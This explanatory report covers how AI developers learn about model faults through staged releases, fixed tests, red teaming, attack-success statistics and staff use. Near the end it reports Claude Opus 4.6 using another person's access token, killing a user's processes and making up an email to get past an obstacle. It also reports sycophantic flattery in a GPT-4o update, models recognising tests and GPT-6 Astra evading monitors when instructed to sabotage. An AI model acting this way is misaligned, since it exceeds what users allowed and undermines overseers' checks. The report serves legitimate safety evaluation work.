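# How AI developers gather safety-relevant knowledge from users and testers

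## What developers need to learn, and from whom

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor) on large language models. A model learns its behaviour from large amounts of text and then from graded practice, rather than from code written line by line, so its developers discover many of its faults by trying it or by hearing from people who have. Much of AI safety work therefore involves learning from hired testers, the developer's own staff, the communities that a system affects, and the public that uses it after release. Developers also use programs in place of users to save time and money.

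The public is by far the largest of these groups. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (spring 2025) that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context". The staff and hired testers who see a model before its release are a small sample of this population.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers collect and clean data, then pre-train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. They refine the base model (post-training) and combine it with other components, such as a chat window, web search and filters for harmful content, to make a usable system. They release that system, then monitor and update it.

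OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI handles the later stages of training in unusual detail, because the company had just withdrawn a faulty April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. In post-training, engineers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the withdrawn update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, so real users' opinions had already influenced the model before any tester tried it.

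OpenAI then runs the candidate model on stored sets of test prompts, and experienced employees hold long conversations with it to look for faults that test scores would not show. Next, OpenAI tests the model for safety. For the most advanced models or risky new products, people inside and outside the company also carry out red teaming, a structured search for failures in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave badly.

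Some of this testing needs no human user. A simulated user is a language model that plays a person using the system under test, and an AI judge is a language model that reads conversations and labels or scores the behaviour in them. Using both, a developer can run and grade far more conversations than its staff could read. But Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that several well-known public test sets rely on AI judges whose reliability researchers still contest.

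The results go into a system card, the document in which a developer reports the tests and known risks of a model at release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, covers capabilities, safeguards against misuse, honesty and the model's welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the company's flagship model that September, draws on several sources of knowledge. It reports mental health tests with simulated users, factual errors in cases that real users had flagged, a simulation based on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, and evaluations by outside bodies.

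Those outside bodies work to a tight timetable. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, received access to a later OpenAI model on 26 October 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Before the release, SecureBio found that an early variant, with the outer filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every one.

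Employees use new models for their own work, which researchers call internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites a definition that covers systems open only to a company's employees and perhaps a few outside experts. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section for reports from an internal pilot period. Even internal use of GPT-6 Astra carried risk because the model could find and exploit security flaws without guidance, so OpenAI required it to pass an alignment evaluation first. OpenAI also restricted access for an initial period before more of its staff could use it as a coding agent.

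Developers introduce new versions to real users gradually. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old one, and the developer compares their ratings and behaviour. After that, a company may widen access in steps. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, reported that OpenAI had opened GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners". GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). In a canary release, software engineers expose more and more users to a new version and set automatic triggers to reverse it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests data leaks and abnormal patterns of tool use as triggers for AI agents.

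After release, the developer monitors the model and fixes faults. The GPT-4o update reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Other faults need smaller fixes. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported somewhat weaker replies about suicide and self-harm than in earlier models, and largely dealt with them through the system prompt. A developer may also decide not to release a model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because it did not stay well enough within its authorisation.

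Affected communities have no fixed place in this sequence. These are groups, whether users or not, who bear a system's harms in ways that others may not notice. OpenAI's 2025 account of its review steps mentions internal experts, red teamers and ordinary users but not affected communities, although some of their members may have been among the outside testers. These communities could help decide what counts as a failure before anyone writes a test, or join the red teaming. Otherwise, their knowledge tends to reach the developer after release, as complaints.

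### Existence, frequency and harm

Developers want to know which failures exist, how often they occur, and how much harm they do and to whom. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be nearly useless for another, so it helps readers of system cards to check which question a given number helps to answer.

A single transcript can be enough to show that a failure exists. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a fault the company named calculator hacking. A model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. Once someone has seen this happen, the developer can write a test for it, but one transcript isn't enough to tell whether it happens in one conversation in a hundred or one in a million.

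To measure how often a fault occurs, developers need a sample that resembles ordinary use. OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour by replaying recent conversations with an unreleased model, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Across the models it studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the estimate for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15 or a little under 7. That is precise enough to be useful for common faults. However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000, and rarer faults can still occur many times at ChatGPT's scale. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users sent one message, a fault at exactly that rate would occur 2,500 times a week.

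Rare failures are hard to find by random sampling. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations and a developer examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million gives only about a 10 per cent chance.

How much harm a failure does depends on the user. A reply about dieting that is harmless to one reader may endanger a fifteen-year-old with an eating disorder. OpenAI accepts that some risks are greater for users under 18, and sets stricter limits for them on subjects including sexual content, emotional reliance and eating disorders. It tests the model against those limits with difficult cases, and warns that the scores don't estimate how often bad replies occur in typical use. The scores also can't measure how many teenagers were harmed, because nobody can determine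 that from a model's answers.

Some harms are known to occur, but little else is known about them. Bengio and colleagues find it well documented that people use AI to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make intimate imagery without consent, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Many of the victims have never used the system that produced the material, so a survey of its users would miss them.

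### Four kinds of knowledge that users hold

Developers can most easily collect what users notice and can report. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down on a reply usually means that something went wrong. Users also complain in public. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 in December 2026, users on Reddit objected that the newer GPT-6 summarised too much, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). OpenAI can learn from a handful of such comments that the trait exists and that some people mind it, but hardly anything about how many do, because contented users seldom post.

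Sometimes only the user knows the facts that determine whether an answer is safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two medical products built on the same model. Given a question about a drug interaction, one passes on the model's immediate answer, while the other has the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. An answer that reads well may be dangerous for a patient with an allergy, and neither the model nor the developer has that information unless the product asks or the patient mentions it. In other cases, the user wants to hide the relevant facts. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of phishing, where a model drafts an ordinary email without access to the malicious web page or attachment that goes with it.

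Tacit knowledge is what a person knows how to do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. A nurse may see at once that a reply would frighten a particular patient, yet be unable to state a rule that separates it from a reassuring one. In the nearest documented case, some expert testers on OpenAI's staff indicated before the GPT-4o update went out that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged the actual fault. Users presumably have such reactions all the time, and a thumbs-down button records their displeasure without the reason. There is also an older argument, from outside AI, that nobody can gather such scattered, unspoken knowledge in one place.

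That same update shows that users can be harmed without noticing. It made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when it should not have. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, yet users who received it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Someone is more likely to press thumbs-up than thumbs-down when the model has just praised their bad plan. These users have evidence of the harm, in the conversation and in what happened afterwards, but have not drawn the conclusion, so a developer who only asks for their opinions will get the wrong answer.

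### What a fixed test set can and cannot answer

Developers can easily rerun a stored set of prompts on every new model and compare models on exactly the same cases, but the set covers only the cases that somebody chose to include. In April 2025, OpenAI's required pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The results of the tests it did have generally looked good. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends supplementing such tests with limited trial releases, because real use brings kinds of questions and behaviour that nobody anticipated.

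People who build test sets also tend to pick hard cases, because they learn nothing from a model that passes everything. OpenAI built the main safety set for GPT-6 Astra around conversations in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Selecting hard cases can also bias comparisons between models. OpenAI's stored jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) came from attacker programs instructed to defeat past GPT models. The older models do worse on them, as OpenAI expected, so some of the newer model's lead may come from how the prompts were selected.

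Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. The model labelled real traffic as a test 5.4 per cent of the time, and conventional test sets, made up mainly of synthetic examples, almost 100 per cent of the time. A model that can tell the difference when asked does not necessarily act on it, but developers can no longer assume that good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. Recent models also show more signs of awareness. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model verbalised this recognition significantly more than its predecessors. OpenAI also saw more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

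Vishwarupe and colleagues make a more general objection. They write the behaviour of a released system as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* the software around it (instructions, memory, tools, interface) and *C* the setting, including who the users are and who supervises them. A test that varies only *M* cannot determine *B* unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference, and in real products they vary and affect behaviour. They also had two independent coders examine 16 public test sets. None of the sets, including one that drew on over a million logs of people talking to chatbots, scored whether an answer helps the user check it. The coders' scale was strict, so a test set that touched on the subject in passing could still receive a zero.

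Hand-picked cases still have an advantage over samples of ordinary traffic. OpenAI considers them better for studying rare but severe dangers. A developer that wants to know how its model responds to a request for help with a biological weapon can write the request itself instead of waiting for one to appear in ordinary traffic.

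## Red teaming: choosing testers, instructing them and using what they find

Before an AI system is released, red teaming is one way to find dangers that existing tests don't cover. Testers record the attacks that worked and pass them to the staff who decide what to fix.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented its own forces and red pieces the enemy. Security specialists later used "red team" for a group that attacks its own side's computer systems to find weaknesses, and "blue team" for the defenders.

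Red teaming is recent in AI. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company brought in outside experts to test DALL·E 2, an image generator, in early 2022, and its earliest efforts relied mainly on human testers. In 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time. Competitions followed, including one in 2024 at NeurIPS, an AI research conference, which a researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) entered and turned into a larger project. Public events can attract attackers whom companies might not have thought to hire, but the organisers have little control over what they know or which risks they test.

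OpenAI's 2024 account also describes how the company runs a red-teaming campaign, from choosing testers to reusing their results. Models and automated attackers have changed a great deal since then, but the steps are still a good outline of the work.

### Setting the scope

OpenAI starts with threat modelling. Staff decide which areas to test first by considering what the new model can probably do, how people might use it and what went wrong with earlier models. Outside testers join later and can refine or widen the list. This order saves time because the staff know the model best, but it also means that testers begin with the developer's idea of what could go wrong.

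The team must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product around it. Tests of the model alone are easier to repeat and compare. Majumdar and colleagues argue that companies concentrate on these tests too much, and so miss failures that arise when a model interacts with real users, other software and an organisation's procedures. They want red teams to question a project from the start, including whether it needs AI at all, and to keep working until the system is retired. This would take far more work than a few weeks of attacks before a launch, and it would need people with enough standing to tell a company that its plan is bad.

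AI agents strengthen the case for testing whole systems. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Testing an agent that can spend money or delete files requires a realistic copy of the tools it will have. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes tests in realistic browsing and office settings for faults such as unauthorised transactions and data loss.

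### How fast a test plan grows

Suppose a company wants to test a health chatbot. It lists eight groups of users (such as teenagers, pregnant women and carers), ten tasks (such as asking about a dose or describing a symptom) and twelve languages, which gives 8 × 10 × 12 = 960 combinations. The company hires 30 testers for 20 hours each, and a conversation takes 15 minutes including notes. The testers can hold 2,400 conversations, an average of 2.5 per combination.

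If the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 20 conversations in a given cell, two or three attempts have only a 10 to 14 per cent chance of revealing it. A 95 per cent chance would take 59 conversations in every cell, or about 14,000 hours of work instead of 600. Language makes the shortage worse, because a tester who speaks two of the twelve languages can work in only 160 of the cells. Testing the chatbot both with and without its safety filters would double the number of cells to 1,920.

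No realistic budget covers all this, so the company has to choose. It can put most of its hours into the few cells where a mistake would do most damage, such as dose questions from teenagers, and accept that it knows little about the others. Or it can borrow a technique from software testing and cover every pair instead of every triple. Just 120 well-chosen conversations can cover every pairing of task and language, task and user group, and user group and language at least once. But a single attempt will usually miss a fault that occurs only occasionally, and some faults may appear only with a particular combination of group, task and language.

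Programs can fill many more cells than people can, but somebody still has to judge the replies in twelve languages. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of language models happens only in English.

### Choosing testers

Security specialists know how attackers get round defences. Domain experts, such as chemists or doctors, can judge whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. Lay people know how ordinary users phrase their questions. People from groups that a system might stereotype or exclude can look for failures that others overlook, but *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that the work distressed participants. OpenAI looks for a mix of testers that suits the model, including scientists, cybersecurity specialists, and people who speak particular languages or know a region's politics.

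Expertise matters most when someone has to judge a model's replies. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, noticed this when one of them labelled over a thousand replies as harmful or not. An annotator who can program can tell whether code would run but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. OpenAI expects the problem to grow, because testers will need more knowledge as models become more capable.

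Experts can still be wrong about users. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One was an engineer whose company had brought in psychologists to guide the design of a therapy chatbot. The psychologists had little experience of how people interact with machines. Their assessment questionnaires worked well enough in a clinic, but chatbot users often found them confusing or unsatisfying, and the company had to shorten them.

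A company's own staff are easy to recruit and already understand the system, but one researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed thought this knowledge made them worse attackers. He said that people who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the training suggests they should be, which is where the model is already defended. Outsiders lack those habits but need time to learn the system. Another interviewee's firm tried a compromise by placing especially aggressive users among its professional testers.

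Professional background affects which attacks people try. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 researchers and engineers, all trained in computer science. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, and two saw it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen studied only single exchanges, in which the tester sends one message and judges one reply. Such tests can't catch a model that gives sound advice at first but gradually starts supporting a user's dangerous plan. Most of the interviewees were doctoral students who made or reused public collections of attack prompts, and only three worked in industry, so companies' private testing may be broader.

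Interviews like these suggest that a team's make-up matters, but they can't show how much. That would take an experiment in which similar teams tested the same system and only their members differed. The closest study covered here used programs instead of people. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated attacker that rewrites its prompts in the character of an invented person. When those characters were expert red teamers, 16 per cent of its attacks succeeded, about 45 per cent more than with the comparison method, and the attacks were more varied. A simulated expert is no substitute for a real one, though, so the result doesn't show which people a company should hire.

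### People or programs

Automated red teaming can produce many more attacks than people can write, but according to OpenAI, these attacks usually lack useful variety. The programs either repeat attacks that already work or come up with new ones that fail. Some of the researchers in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study also complained that thousands of prompts may differ by only a few words.

A program rewarded only for successful attacks tends to repeat one trick that works. In 2024 OpenAI tried to fix this by splitting the job between two models. One generated examples of things ChatGPT should refuse to help with, such as stealing a car. OpenAI trained the other with reinforcement learning to trick ChatGPT into helping. This second model earned a reward when an attack achieved the specific goal, and a further reward when the attack differed from its earlier ones.

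Ren and colleagues report 15 red teamers' views on automated attack tools. Eleven had high hopes for the tools but did not rely on those available to them, which they called inaccurate or poorly suited to the work. One said that people who know a field would have to supply the first examples before a program could learn to attack in it. These complaints come from particular workplaces and are already becoming dated. In 2026, OpenAI used its latest internal automated attackers to check GPT-6 Astra.

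People and programs also work well together, and it seems best for human testers to supply the ideas and for a program to generate many versions of them. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, but good examples were scarce. He had ChatGPT rewrite each one in several ways, and his whole team adopted the method.

### Which version, and how much access

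Testers given an early model without safeguards can discover what it is capable of, but they can't tell whether the planned safeguards will work. If they test the finished product instead, they see what a user would see, but changes are harder to make by then. OpenAI therefore lets testers try several versions during a campaign if the goals call for it.

Outside organisations can join a company's own campaign or run separate assessments. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent laboratories apply their own methods to early versions of its models and reach their own conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says such assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise that the developer lacks.

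Evaluators' independence depends partly on technical details. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that Anthropic gives outside evaluators access with settings that prevent the company from storing their prompts and the model's replies. A company that kept the prompts could train its next model on them, even by accident, and spoil the test. The evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so it could try to reproduce them on the early snapshots and the final model.

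In September 2026 the two companies promised to go further by embedding outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators who work inside a company could see problems while they are still easy to fix. They might also adopt the company's assumptions, as the researcher in Ren and colleagues' study thought internal testers did, so a company might do well to replace them from time to time.

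Lawmakers and regulators are beginning to require some access for outside evaluators. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. These audits check compliance, so a company could pass one even if its model has undiscovered faults.

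### Writing the instructions

A brief usually describes the model and its safeguards, explains how to use the testing interface, names the priority areas and tells testers how to document what they find. The main choice is how much freedom to give testers. In 2024 OpenAI gave testers of GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, the fairly open task of exploring what the model could do, assessing new risks and stress-testing the safeguards as developers improved them. An open brief makes sense for a new ability like speech, because nobody has a good list of its dangers yet.

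A directed brief makes sure testers cover the important areas and produce results that staff can compare, but it can become too narrow. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees helped to test a system that wrote comments on a social media platform. Each of the four people on his team watched for a different set of banned keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the lists. Another interviewee, invited as an expert by a government project, received four to five thousand sensitive terms. The task was to write prompts and see whether the model would repeat the terms, so a cruel or misleading reply that contained none of them would have passed.

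That expert's manager also told testers to use their imagination and skip any attack already documented online, assuming engineers would have fixed it. This was a poor instruction because old attacks sometimes work again on a new model, and testers who skip them won't find out.

A developer can begin with an open search and then give testers a directed brief for the areas where they found the most problems. Using both approaches costs more than using either alone, but the developer gets new examples and a careful look at the worst of them.

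### Recording and rating what testers find

A useful record contains the whole conversation, the model's exact version and settings, and any failed attempts. Testers naturally save their successes, but nobody can calculate a success rate without the failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, wanted to reanalyse published attacks but had to run new experiments because the logged data were not detailed enough.

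OpenAI's staff then compare each example with the company's policies. An example may break an existing rule, be allowed under one, or show that the company needs a new one. Some campaigns deliberately explore subjects that no rule clearly covers. The testers' sense that something is wrong may then be the only guide, which is a good reason to ask them for an explanation as well as a transcript.

Severity is hard to judge. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether the reply could cause harm. In one example, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. It had complied, in a way, but nobody would have believed the story. For weapons and hacking, they counted any reply that complied and gave steps as a successful attack, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, they also required a plausible harmful consequence.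 Others might choose different criteria, but readers can see which ones were used.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on the scoring program's criteria. To test whether this mattered, Wan and colleagues used eight common automated evaluators to score the same 1,040 replies from two models. The share of attacks judged successful ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the evaluator and the model.

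The choice of evaluator changed which model looked safer. The human labels showed little difference between the two. One evaluator rated the newer model as safer, partly because it failed to flag fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the older one as safer, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. The human labels came from one person and could themselves be wrong, but the disagreement among the programs doesn't depend on them.

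A severity rating also leaves out frequency, which developers have to estimate from ordinary use before they can rank their repairs.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Red-teaming reports most often give the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful reply each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 per cent.

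Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a real comparison. Researchers had reported that a new attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an established one only 31 per cent, but they had used the best of 392 replies to each request for the new attack and a single reply for the old one. Chouldechova's team then sent plain harmful requests to another model 50 times each, with its randomness turned up, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best specialised attack in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88 per cent, although with a different judge.

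Both ways of counting are useful, since a casual user may ask once and give up, while a determined attacker can easily repeat a request hundreds of times. But the results can mislead readers who compare a single-try figure with one based on hundreds of tries, or who aren't told the number of tries.

Errors by the judge can also create a false difference. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is *t*α + *f*(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues take two systems that both truly fail half the time and a judge that classifies 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly. The measured rates can still be 60 per cent and 46 per cent, for example if *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3 for one system, and *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the other. A developer should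 therefore check the judge against human labels separately for each model, since equal overall accuracy can hide different error rates.

Also, some supposedly harmful requests are harmless. One widely used study included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. If a model answers it, the answer counts towards the attack success rate, even though answering it isn't wrong.

These objections apply to numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming is still valuable for showing that a failure exists.

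### Repeatable tests and retests

After checking the quality of a campaign's results, OpenAI turns them into automated tests that it can run on later models. Majumdar and colleagues say that a company should also track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix hasn't caused new problems. They warn that red teaming without these steps is only for show. A company doesn't have to fix everything that testers find, but it should know which problems it has decided to leave unfixed.

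For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, added new rounds of automated attacks, and used difficult requests from real conversations and human red teamers. It also checked for unnecessary refusals, because a model can avoid harmful answers simply by refusing too many requests. OpenAI reported that the model had improved on both counts.

Stored attacks become less useful over time. OpenAI describes red teaming as capturing risks at one moment, and a model can learn to resist a particular wording but remain vulnerable to a slightly different one. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a pass may not mean that the model behaved well. Staff therefore need to read some of the transcripts behind the scores, and testers need to keep trying new attacks.

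Outsiders can rarely repeat red-teaming campaigns. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that many are conducted in private and end in a terse summary in a system card. OpenAI's overview for GPT-6 Astra refers to rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing but contains no figures for the number of testers, their hours or their languages, so readers can't tell how extensive the external testing was.

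Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of a successful attack could help people who want to use it. But they could routinely publish the size of a team, the hours it worked, the languages it covered and the safeguards it faced, because these details would be of little help to an attacker.

### Inside the companies

A sensible procedure can still fail if the organisation doesn't want to hear the results. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, red teaming usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before its public release, when a serious finding can delay the launch. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders, known as the blue team, win. Another red team broke into the systems behind a weather-prediction product and exposed a flaw that the defenders couldn't repair.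 Furious leaders ordered the team to stop. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

Few of the testers had much contact with users. Some tried to imagine a user's point of view, but when the interviewers asked whom they were protecting, they gave vague answers, such as people who believe things easily, teenagers, or the customers of a shopping platform. One exception was a tester whose team had surveyed users and found that older people who got false information from the system were unlikely to trust it again.

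Ren and colleagues conclude that subtle risks to vulnerable users go unnoticed until after release. This is plausible, since a tester with only a vague understanding of teenagers is likely to miss what would harm them. But the interviews mainly show that testers' understanding of such users was vague. The researchers did not follow the products after release to see which harms appeared. Their participants were young, mostly male and all in China, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, so the results may not hold for larger or better-funded teams elsewhere.

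Their account of working conditions is worrying. Red teams were small and often junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team was four part-time interns. Testers spent long periods looking at violent or sexual material, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. One woman said managers gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography to female staff, after men had objected to it or left. These conditions harm the testers and must also weaken the results, because exhausted people with little authority are badly placed to insist that a company fix something.

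### What a person could do with the output

Red teamers usually stop once they have obtained a harmful reply. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that it is more important to measure uplift, the increase in what a person can do with the model compared with the tools they already have. Alarming text about a weapon may provide little uplift if anyone could find the same information with a search engine, or if no novice could follow it.

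Their method compares the model working alone, people working with the model, and people working without it, using ordinary resources such as web search. Uplift is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. If 5 per cent of novices complete a task without the model and 15 per cent complete it with the model, the uplift is 3. The model-only condition shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer. Participants can't attempt the dangerous task itself, so they do a safe one that resembles it, and the researchers have to show that success at the safe task predicts success at the dangerous one.

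The ratio is unreliable when unaided people almost never succeed, and the uplift is infinite if nobody in the comparison group completes the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite result as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial one lucky participant would be enough to trigger that warning. They recommend large samples, which many existing trials lack. Human trials can also take months, while new models arrive much faster, so they propose using cheaper test scores to predict uplift and saving human trials for spot checks and worrying cases.

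Red teaming remains useful for deciding which abilities deserve such a trial, but uplift is the wrong measure for many failures that testers find. For example, a teenager who receives dangerous advice about dieting has no harmful task to complete, and the harm comes from the reply itself. To judge that harm, a developer needs to know how the teenager would read the reply and what they would do next. Few of the red teamers in Ren and colleagues' study were in a position to know this.

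## Staff judgement and small trial releases

Employees also learn about a model by using it without trying to break it. An engineer using it to fix a program, or a colleague chatting with it for an afternoon, may notice a habit that no attack would expose, such as praising every idea. Staff judgement means what a developer's employees conclude from using a model themselves, rather than from its scores on fixed tests. Because employees are few and unlike most users, companies also release new versions to a small part of the public before everyone gets them.

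Staff judgement and the results of small trial releases can conflict. When they did at OpenAI in April 2025, the company relied on the trial results, released an update, and had to withdraw it within days.

### Hands-on testing before launch

OpenAI calls its employees' long conversations with a new model "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers, who consider whether the answers feel helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. They know it well, but OpenAI says they also rely on judgement and taste. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that a team called Model Behavior ran the check on the April 2025 update. The team had worked on ChatGPT's tone for years, so its members knew how earlier versions sounded.

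Testers like these are good at noticing qualities that build up over a conversation. An AI judge that scores one reply at a time may well pass a compliment because it is harmless on its own, but someone who has received twelve in a row will find them strange. A tester can also follow up a suspicion immediately, for example by proposing a terrible plan to see whether the model praises that too.

Testers can't say how common a fault is, and they will miss many of the rarer faults. They also know they are testing, and few of them will bring the model a real crisis of their own.

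Testers' reactions can still suggest what to study, even if they point to the wrong cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2024 thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The new feature prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected people's emotional wellbeing, conducted with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice mode made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although lonely people may simply use it more.

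### Daily use inside the company

Employees who rely on a model for their work give it longer and messier tasks than a tester would invent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company collected feedback from its staff. Late in training, Anthropic gave staff several successive versions of the model, and more people used them over time. At several points it asked for reports of worrying or surprising behaviour, and it took comments through informal channels throughout. This produced hundreds of observations.

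In one alarming case, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but had not logged it in. The model searched the company's systems, found an access token it had identified as someone else's, and used it. In another case, when a process it had started appeared to be broken, it shut down every process the user had running on that system. It also destroyed a user's unsaved code changes.

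To measure what these stories described, Anthropic built new tests for what it called overly agentic behaviour, meaning actions that a user has not approved and would not want. One set contained more than a hundred realistic coding tasks, on which an AI judge scored the model for qualities such as honesty and caution before destructive actions. The tests confirmed the fault that staff had found. Opus 4.6 did modestly better than its predecessor on the coding tasks, but when it operated a computer through its screen, it was notably more likely to get round an obstacle without permission, for instance by making up an email. Instructions in the prompt reduced the problem in coding but not in screen use.

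People don't notice or report every incident, so Anthropic had another Claude model check about 10 per cent of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, during internal use. The check found more incidents of the same kinds but nothing worse. OpenAI monitored all of GPT-6 Astra's activity during internal use, including its written reasoning. It also compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks in Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. However, Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out sabotage.

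Internal use is a good way to find faults in coding agents, because AI companies employ many programmers, but a poor way to learn how a model treats a lonely pensioner or a patient who misunderstands a dose. Unlike most users, employees also know what the model is and what it tends to get wrong, and they can ask the people who trained it.

### A/B tests, alpha tests and early-access partners

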